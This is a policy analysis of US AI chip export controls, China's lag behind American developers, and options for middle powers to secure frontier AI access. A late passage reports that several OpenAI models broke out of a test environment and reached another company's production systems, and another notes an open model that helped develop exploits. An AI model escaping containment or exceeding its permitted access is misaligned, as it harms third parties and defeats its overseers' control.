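The calculation assumes that the Chinese developer gets no more chips while it waits. If its computing power grows by a factor of g a year, the time falls to ln 5 ÷ (ln r + ln g) years. The leading AI supercomputers have doubled in performance every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how many months it takes to reach the fixed level. The last column is for a developer that starts with a tenth of the computing power.

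| Yearly fall in computing power needed | One fifth, no growth | One fifth, growing 2.5-fold a year | One tenth, growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| 6-fold | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| 60-fold | 5 | 4 | 6 |

With growth included, the two slower rates give times of 7 and 10 months, close to the lags that Epoch and CAISI measure between the two countries. A Chinese developer could therefore be seven months behind without any secret advantage. The American developer keeps advancing in the meantime, so a Chinese developer that reaches the old level is still behind the frontier. If both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, the lag stays constant.

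Halving the Chinese developer's computing power adds only three or four months to its lag at the two slower rates. Controls could therefore greatly reduce China's stock of chips while only modestly increasing its lag. Such a small increase is hard to detect because estimates of the lag for the same period differ by about as much. The US share of new computing power rose from about 60% in 2022 to 78% in early 2026, according to Epoch figures cited by Banyan Hill, without an obvious increase in the lag. The lack of an obvious increase is weak evidence against the controls, because the expected increase was small.

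The arithmetic is limited because it assumes that capability depends only on training computation and that both developers learn of better methods at the same time. American laboratories now publish less, which should lengthen the lag, while distillation should shorten it. The one-fifth figure also compares two countries, and a single Chinese developer may have much less than a fifth of what OpenAI or Google has. That developer could put a larger share of its chips into one training run, but would then have fewer for experiments and for serving customers.

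### Slower progress or better methods

Supporters of the controls think the restrictions have slowed China down. The shortage of chips and the delays at Moonshot and Z.AI fit this view. In February 2025, when demand for its R1 model soared, DeepSeek had to stop selling new credit to developers because it didn't have enough servers. Publishing a model's weights lets others run it on their own chips, but earns the company that made it little money to spend on the next one.

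The chip shortage may also affect recruitment. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories find it hard to attract researchers from the United States, partly because researchers with few chips have less freedom to try new ideas. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also earn about an eighth as much as those in the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The pay gap could explain most of this retention even without export controls.

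Chan expects limits on computing power to slow mainly the pretraining of flagship models, rather than the post-training that refines existing ones. But SemiAnalysis figures cited by Qian show post-training growing from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. If Chinese developers follow the same path, a chip shortage will slow their smaller releases too.

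Chatham House sees the controls mainly as a spur to better engineering. It cites DeepSeek's highly competitive models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. More recently, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was late, and claimed that a new design made the 750-billion-parameter model perform like one with two to three trillion. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests, though the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

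These examples show that Chinese developers are good at economising, but they are weaker evidence that the controls made them so. If improvements in everyone's methods cut computing requirements three- to sixfold a year, a developer that matches an American model eight months later should need only a half to a third as much computing power. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on H800s, so its success shows little about training on much weaker chips. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, American companies can use it on far more hardware. The prices CAISI compared depend on profit margins and subsidies as well as efficiency.

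It is easier to see that the controls have encouraged chip production in China. Developers are rewriting their software for Huawei's chips, at considerable expense, because they can't count on getting Nvidia's. This could eventually leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI than it had in 2022. For now, there are too few domestic chips to replace Nvidia's, so China has a serious shortage of computing power even as its chip industry grows. Whether the controls were worthwhile for the United States depends largely on whether the most important AI advances come before Chinese factories can meet demand.

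### Whether computing power is a good measure of danger

Even if controls keep Chinese models several months behind, they may not stop the uses that the US government says it fears. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy confuses a model's size with the danger it poses. Ukraine's army uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of an H200's performance. Chinese researchers have built an image dataset, Zhousidun, for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Chip controls at today's limits would not prevent either kind of work. Gupta and Reddie would rather define a weapon by what a system can do and what its users intend, and test directly for dangerous abilities.

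Their argument is persuasive for specialised military software but less so for hacking with general-purpose models. The closed American models, most of which were trained with far more computing power, were clearly better than K3 at the hardest hacking tasks. This suggests that the ability to train large models still matters for at least one of the dangers BIS lists, although American developers' different data and methods could also explain the gap.

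The controls seem to delay such a danger rather than prevent it. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 had the hacking ability of a leading American model from four months earlier, and anyone could download it. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack on a known flaw. A user who runs the model privately can also remove its safeguards. The four-month delay is useful mainly if software companies spend it using the American models to find and repair flaws.

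Gupta and Reddie also say that a control without a clear definition of the harm is easy to bargain away. They cite the H200, which the administration released for China after negotiating over money and industrial advantage, without testing how China might misuse it. This is a fair criticism of how the decision was made, but a direct test of danger would have its own problems. BIS licenses a chip before anyone has trained a model on it, and a hospital or an army could use the same chip.

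### Costs to American suppliers

Estimates of what controls cost American companies mostly cover the whole chip industry. In a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market around each announcement, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell afterwards. The study is a poor guide to Nvidia's losses because it covers many products besides AI chips and ends before demand for those chips boomed.

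The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and lead them to cut research spending by about a quarter. Both figures are for a complete break in trade, which is much more than the current controls require. The foundation also assumed that companies would cut research roughly in line with revenue, although a company with booming sales elsewhere would have little reason to.

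Nvidia's accounts show that its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, grew despite the early controls, from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, though it fell from 21% to 13% of the company's total. The larger cost to Nvidia came after the April 2025 restriction on its H20 chip. That August, Jensen Huang, its chief executive, estimated that China could have been a $50 billion market for the company that year. He had an interest in giving a high figure, but even half of it would be far more than the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took for unsold H20s.

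Nvidia did not really lose all of that revenue, because it could sell scarce chips to other customers instead. The November 2026 rule is a wider test of whether it can do so. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Bloomberg found that data centres in Asia now had spare capacity. While chips remain scarce, Nvidia can probably sell those servers elsewhere. If demand weakens, the loss of sales to Chinese customers and to the foreign data centres that used to serve them will reduce its revenue.

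## How the controls affect efforts to develop frontier AI in more countries

US chip controls mainly target China, but a European or Canadian frontier model would depend on the same chips. Exporters can generally send them to most of Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia without a licence, but the US government could change this quickly. The June 2026 letter that cut allies off from Anthropic's best models made their dependence much harder to ignore.

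### Four ways to have frontier AI at home

People who want AI in more countries can mean different things. An American cloud company could build a data centre in Norway and run American models there. An American laboratory could open a second research site in Paris. A group of middle powers could train a model together. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have money, talent or supply-chain assets relevant to AI. A government could also download a model's published weights and run the model on its own machines.

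Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people use "sovereignty" for everything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. They prefer to ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost. The answers differ a lot between the four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What another state can refuse at the start | What it can withdraw later | What the country keeps |
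|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned data centre | Chips | New chips, and the models that run there | The building, the power supply and chips it might be able to seize |
| American laboratory's second site | Chips, the parent company's weights and any controlled technology | New chips, updated weights and computing power in the United States | Staff and what they know |
| Joint model by middle powers | Chips and American coding agents | New chips, coding agents and rented computing power | The weights, the staff and the installed chips |
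| Local use of open weights | Chips, and publication of the next model | New chips, and downloads from foreign websites | Copies already made, and the installed chips |

Every row includes chips, which for frontier work nearly always come from Nvidia or another American designer. A foreign-owned data centre is the easiest arrangement to get and adds the least independence. A joint project and open weights would both leave the country with a model that nobody can switch off, but only the joint project would develop one at the frontier.

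Most national programmes so far involve foreign companies. According to figures from the CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of the projects it covers have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

### A model built by a coalition

Abecassis and colleagues, in a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose that middle powers pool their computing power, researchers and data to train frontier models together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the argument, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. The cost of training doesn't depend on the number of users, so ten countries can share it and each run its own copies for its users.

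The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the cluster for it about $20.6 billion. Ten countries could easily afford that. It assumes the computing power would come from existing public supercomputers and from five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Leicht expects none of the gigafactories to operate before 2028. When complete, the five would together have around 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to one xAI site, Colossus 2.

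Abecassis and colleagues don't think the coalition has to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with less money, and suggest concentrating on research that depends less on scale, such as making models more reliable. The plan has a serious gap, because it is meant to protect its members from being cut off but assumes continued access to American chips. They acknowledge this assumption in their notes and say that ending the dependence would take a parallel investment in semiconductors.

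Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, arrives at a far higher price. Writing just after the June letter, he estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
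| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says his chip and data-centre numbers could be far off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. The staff figure includes pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for founders, and about $10 billion to replace the shares that researchers would forfeit by leaving American laboratories. He calls the $80 billion for voters and host regions "effectively a package of bribes", and notes that some governments were already considering such payments.

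The two estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. The Oxford Martin projection covers one training run and one cluster, though according to the memo a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht counts all the computing power a laboratory would use in four years, including experiments and coding agents. His approach seems closer to how laboratories now work. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining takes a shrinking share of their computing power, so the cost of the biggest run is a poor guide to the cost of staying competitive.

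Even a well-funded project might not be able to buy enough chips. Leicht thinks a government that had just stopped foreigners from using a frontier model would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell 3 million chips to a project trying to build an equivalent. Nvidia would probably lobby for the sale because it wants more customers. The project would also need American coding agents until it had its own, and he reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rivals.

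The coalition might not hold together either. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project that Washington opposed. The United States could also tempt a member to leave by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls. He proposes that members irreversibly commit money, researchers and infrastructure at the start. In return, they would own the laboratory, much as European governments backed and owned Airbus.

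He doubts that any of this will happen, because finance ministers would have to stake their budgets on a technology that many of them still consider speculative, with no clear way of earning the money back. Yet he also rejects cheaper versions that would produce a model some months behind. He argues that the project is justified only if the United States keeps its best models to itself, since otherwise a country can buy access. A model that lags behind would be useless in that situation, because a follower couldn't observe or distil the American ones.

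Leicht's argument goes too far. A bank that lost Fable 5 in June would have been much better off with a weaker model than with none. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a lot of defensive security work, such as reviewing code and sorting through system logs, doesn't need the best model. Abecassis and colleagues argue that their project would be worthwhile even if it fell short of its goal, because members would still gain researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht's argument is stronger for military uses or cyberattacks, where a rival with a better model could do damage that a weaker model couldn't prevent.

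### Importing models and hosting laboratories

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht favours importing AI for most countries, because firms, ministries and armies with weaker AI may lose to those with stronger AI, and middle powers are very unlikely to build the strongest themselves. He worries that national developers fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into one can keep believing that it is dealing with the problem, and may push its own companies to use an inferior product to keep the developer in business.

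A country that relies on imported AI faces several risks, which call for different precautions. A supplier may raise prices or offer a worse service, so buyers should be able to switch. A supplier may also divert scarce computing power to other customers, and since nobody can stockpile AI answers, the buyer needs contracts with suppliers in several places and some data centres of its own. For the worst case, a complete cut-off, Leicht suggests secure national computing facilities for the most sensitive work and a fallback developer, such as Mistral, that several allies support together.

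He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the large developers that set terms for whole economies. Ordinary subscriptions offer little protection because young companies often change their prices and products. The nearest example he gives is the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which had stalled when he wrote.

A country may have more influence over a supplier that does some of its work there. Leicht compares hosts of AI data centres to oil producers. A group of countries that could take offline a tenth of the world's computing power for running models could push up prices everywhere, even if the group normally used much of that power itself. A host could also threaten a laboratory's local staff, property and data centres if the laboratory broke its contract.

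That threat works best against a company that breaks its contract by choice. Anthropic withdrew its models in June because the US government ordered it to, and French pressure on a Paris office could not have lifted the order, though it might have given Anthropic another reason to lobby against it. A host that shut down an American data centre would also deter other investors. Leicht accepts that Washington should keep some firm limits on how much technology moves abroad, since it would probably punish a scheme that looked like an attempt to take its laboratories.

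Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper measures, which they call a layered strategy. They say important users should have at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Governments should store the model's weights themselves, keep enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching to it. The strategy also includes negotiated guarantees of access to frontier models, regional pooling of computing power, training and retaining skilled people, and basic cybersecurity.

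Government-controlled computing for sensitive work would cost an estimated tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost single-digit millions, and testing models and training specialists would cost tens of millions a year. Together, these would cost less than 1% of Leicht's figure of $500 billion for a typical country.

Efforts that rely on open-weight models depend on decisions in both Beijing and Washington. China's draft controls could delay the next release. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies protested, and Microsoft, Nvidia and others soon issued their own statement. Under such restrictions, American cloud companies could stop hosting the Chinese models that some countries had counted on in case Washington limited their access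 to American ones. Those countries could still run stored copies if they had enough chips. Moonshot recommends systems of at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. At $30,000 per processor, the processors for one system would cost about $2 million, and a national service would need many such systems.

Britain has followed much of this advice. Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies planned to release an open-weight model in late 2026. The model is being trained on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users still lost access to Anthropic's models along with everyone else, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski think the country's remaining exposure is mainly a matter for diplomacy.

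### An American-led partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the US government, its allies and the big Western AI companies share a single frontier project, with the United States as the leading partner. The plans above all treat the United States as a supplier or an obstacle. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get different levels of access and technology according to what they pay.

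He compares this shared project with leaving development to companies or to one government, and ranks it best for legitimacy, safety and avoiding conflict or misuse. He ranks it second, behind a national project, for protection against theft, and last for feasibility. The United States would have something to gain by including allies, who would bring money, chip-making companies, researchers and electricity. If it refused, they could threaten to start their own project, although he considers this a distant second best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

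Belfield proposes supporting the project with a "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import large numbers of advanced chips. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons works in a similar way for nuclear material. Only a few allied countries make the chips, and a country that failed an inspection would soon fall behind using the chips it already had.

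He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, could antagonise China and would divide countries into those that may develop frontier AI and those that may not, which the Gulf states might resent most. The agreement would also be a problem for countries worried about American decisions, because the clusters would be in the United States, under American security, and Washington would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners. The partners could complain or leave, but they would have paid for part of a frontier model without being sure of keeping it.

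### Whether controls concentrate or disperse development

Export controls limit the supply of chips and often favour companies from the country that imposes them, as with the exemption for American owners in Malaysia. A government that wants frontier computing power in its country quickly therefore has a reason to invite an American owner. The US share of new computing power is rising, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove that the controls caused the rise.

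People have also long argued that controls drive countries to find alternatives. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states at the centre of economic networks use that position against others, which they called "weaponized interdependence". A state can monitor what passes through the network (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples were internet infrastructure and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions.

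Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to AI, where a few companies in one or two countries control access to the technology. They see the June letter as closing a chokepoint and expect repeated use of such chokepoints to speed up the search for other suppliers. They report President Emmanuel Macron's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski's best precedent is satellite navigation. GPS was free to use, but the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although most of the countries paying for it were American allies. Russia revived its system and China built another. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that promises of access are never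 fully credible, even between allies.

Galileo also shows how slow this can be. European transport ministers released funds for it in 2002, over American objections, and the first services began in December 2016. In 2024 Europe had to launch four of the satellites on rockets from the American company SpaceX because its own new rocket was late. If an AI project took as long as Galileo, the frontier would have advanced many times before it finished.

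Other attempts to get around a chokepoint have failed. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a channel for trading with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, because European companies feared losing American business more than they wanted Iranian customers. Governments could build Galileo by paying for satellites, but INSTEX needed private companies to take that risk. A joint frontier model would need both public money and the cooperation of companies with a lot to lose in the United States, especially Nvidia.

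So far the controls seem to have done more to get other countries spending on AI and running models than to spread frontier development. Many governments now pay for national data centres or adapt open models, but Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Six months is too short to judge how governments will respond to the June letter. China has had four years to respond to the chip controls, but it is a poor guide for other countries because it has a huge home market and already had several strong AI developers.

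### When building would pay: an illustration

A country deciding whether to build its own capability faces a problem similar to buying insurance. Suppose a coalition would spend Leicht's $500 billion evenly, or $125 billion a year, and its own model would fully protect it from the loss caused by a cut-off. Let p be the chance of a cut-off in a given year and L the loss. The spending pays if

p × L > $125 billion

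As an illustration, if the loss would be $1 trillion, the break-even chance is 125 ÷ 1,000, or 12.5% a year. That loss would equal about 4% of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia. The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks and almost certainly cost far less.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption, for a loss of $1 trillion | Break-even chance per year |
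|---|---|
| The project works and prevents the whole loss | 12.5% |
| The project has only an even chance of working | 25% |
| Open-weight models would prevent $600 billion of the loss anyway | About 31% |
| Customers end up paying half the cost | 6.25% |

The third row matters most in choosing between a joint project and a layered strategy. If a cheap fallback already prevents most of the damage, the expensive project should be judged by how much of the remaining damage it would prevent. But a fallback that is good enough today may be much less useful in three years if the gap between open and closed models widens.

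The simple formula also treats the chance of a cut-off as fixed. A coalition that announced a plan to catch up with American laboratories might provoke the restrictions it feared. Leicht expects the project to take about two years to deploy a frontier model, and until then its members would be paying without full protection. But a believable guarantee of access that cut the yearly chance of a cut-off from 15% to 5% would make the project a bad investment under the assumptions in the first row.

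### Whether more developers would be safer

People who want frontier AI developed in fewer places worry that a model's weights will be stolen. A thief needs only one copy, so the risk grows with the number of sites that hold the weights. If, for example, each site had a 5% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft across four independent sites would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Protection against determined states takes level 4 or 5, and he wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3. A new laboratory in a hurry would have trouble doing better.

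A new developer could also make the race worse. After spending $500 billion to catch up, the governments behind it would find it politically difficult to delay a release for more testing. Belfield also fears that some country would use weak rules to attract developers, becoming a "compute haven" as others have become tax havens.

People who want more developers worry about what a government or company could do with a monopoly. Belfield thinks a single national project could be misused to undermine democracy at home, and that rival states might respond to it with threats or attacks. With concentration, one decision or failure also affects everyone. The companies that defended open weights in July argued that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Many of these companies profit from open models, but the June cut-off showed that the danger is real.

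In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. If one of the most experienced developers can make that mistake, less experienced ones probably will too, but the incident also gives little reason to trust the few existing developers without outside checks.

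Some of this dispute comes from treating sites and developers as the same thing. An American laboratory that keeps its weights in both California and Paris adds a target for thieves, but no new competitor. The second site would protect users against a fire or a power failure in California, but do little to protect them against an order from the US government. A joint model by middle powers would protect them against such an order, but it would add both a competitor and a target. Belfield's shared project could reduce the number of competitors if it absorbed existing ones, but it would give one organisation even more power. Running published weights locally adds little risk of theft because anyone can already download them, although the user has to provide the safeguards.

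A coalition might be more careful than a single government because its members would have to agree. Abecassis and colleagues want the coalition to make responsible development a main aim, partly to attract researchers who are uneasy about secretive companies. They also expect its members' differing interests to make it harder to withhold a model from others. That would help a country seeking access, but it could make a dangerous model harder to contain.

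### Making access more dependable

Governments could reduce the demand for rival projects by making access to existing models more predictable. Woodward and Rogoyski ask states with frontier developers to publish their criteria and procedure for restricting a model. For example, the US government could promise to restrict a model only if official testers had shown that it posed a specific danger that no freely available model did. The government would still want an exception for emergencies, but without a short time limit and a duty to consult allies, that exception could leave allies as uncertain as before.

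They also want developers to prepare for partial restrictions, so that a government can stop public access to a model without cutting off allied cybersecurity agencies, hospitals or power companies. An agreed list of essential foreign users would have prevented some of the harm in June. Keeping it up to date would take work, and every user on it would be another possible route for misuse.

A stronger guarantee would resemble agreements on energy or defence supplies, with advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation if access ends. The buyer would need it from the US government, since a company can't lawfully promise to ignore an export control. Even a government's promise may not last. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue their nuclear cooperation after the war, but Congress passed a law in 1946 that ended most of it. Britain built its own bomb and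 tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had shown it could also make a hydrogen bomb.

A guarantee is more dependable if the buyer can enforce it alone. A developer could place a copy of its weights in a secure data centre in the buyer's country, under a licence that allowed the government to keep running the model if the service stopped. The copy would soon be outdated, but it would give the country time to find another supplier. BIS could still block the transfer with a letter, and the developer would want to be sure nobody could steal the weights.

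That gives host countries a reason to accept demanding security standards. The US agreements with the Gulf states already tie chips to security promises, but Washington decides whether the host has done enough. Under Belfield's proposed chip agreement, an international agency would check compliance, which could make approval depend less on political favour. The agreement would work better for middle powers if passing the check gave a country the right to buy chips, rather than permission to buy them from a supplier that could still refuse. Exporting governments may not want to give up the power to refuse.

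Belfield also describes a technical safeguard for shared clusters, in which the chips would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature. A Dutch or Canadian partner could then block a run in a data centre it didn't control. But one partner could also use this veto to stall the whole project, so members would have to agree in advance which reasons for refusing were legitimate. Chipmakers would also need time to develop the feature and build it into new chips.

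Countries that can't get a guarantee by asking may try to bargain for one. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield": if the United States stopped chip sales to the joint project, the coalition would restrict supplies of lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. The coalition would aim the threat partly at Nvidia, which would lose business if its suppliers couldn't expand and might lobby Washington to keep selling. Leicht admits this is a very risky use of some of the coalition's best assets.

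The threat has practical weaknesses too. TSMC buys the ASML machines used to make Nvidia's chips, so an embargo would hurt Taiwan first. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, which Washington could withhold in return. And an embargo would work much more slowly than a cut-off of access to models. Access can end within hours, while a chip factory that gets no new machines can keep using its old ones, at least until they need spare parts. A coalition would therefore do better to use lithography as leverage when negotiating supply contracts than to rely on it after a cut-off.
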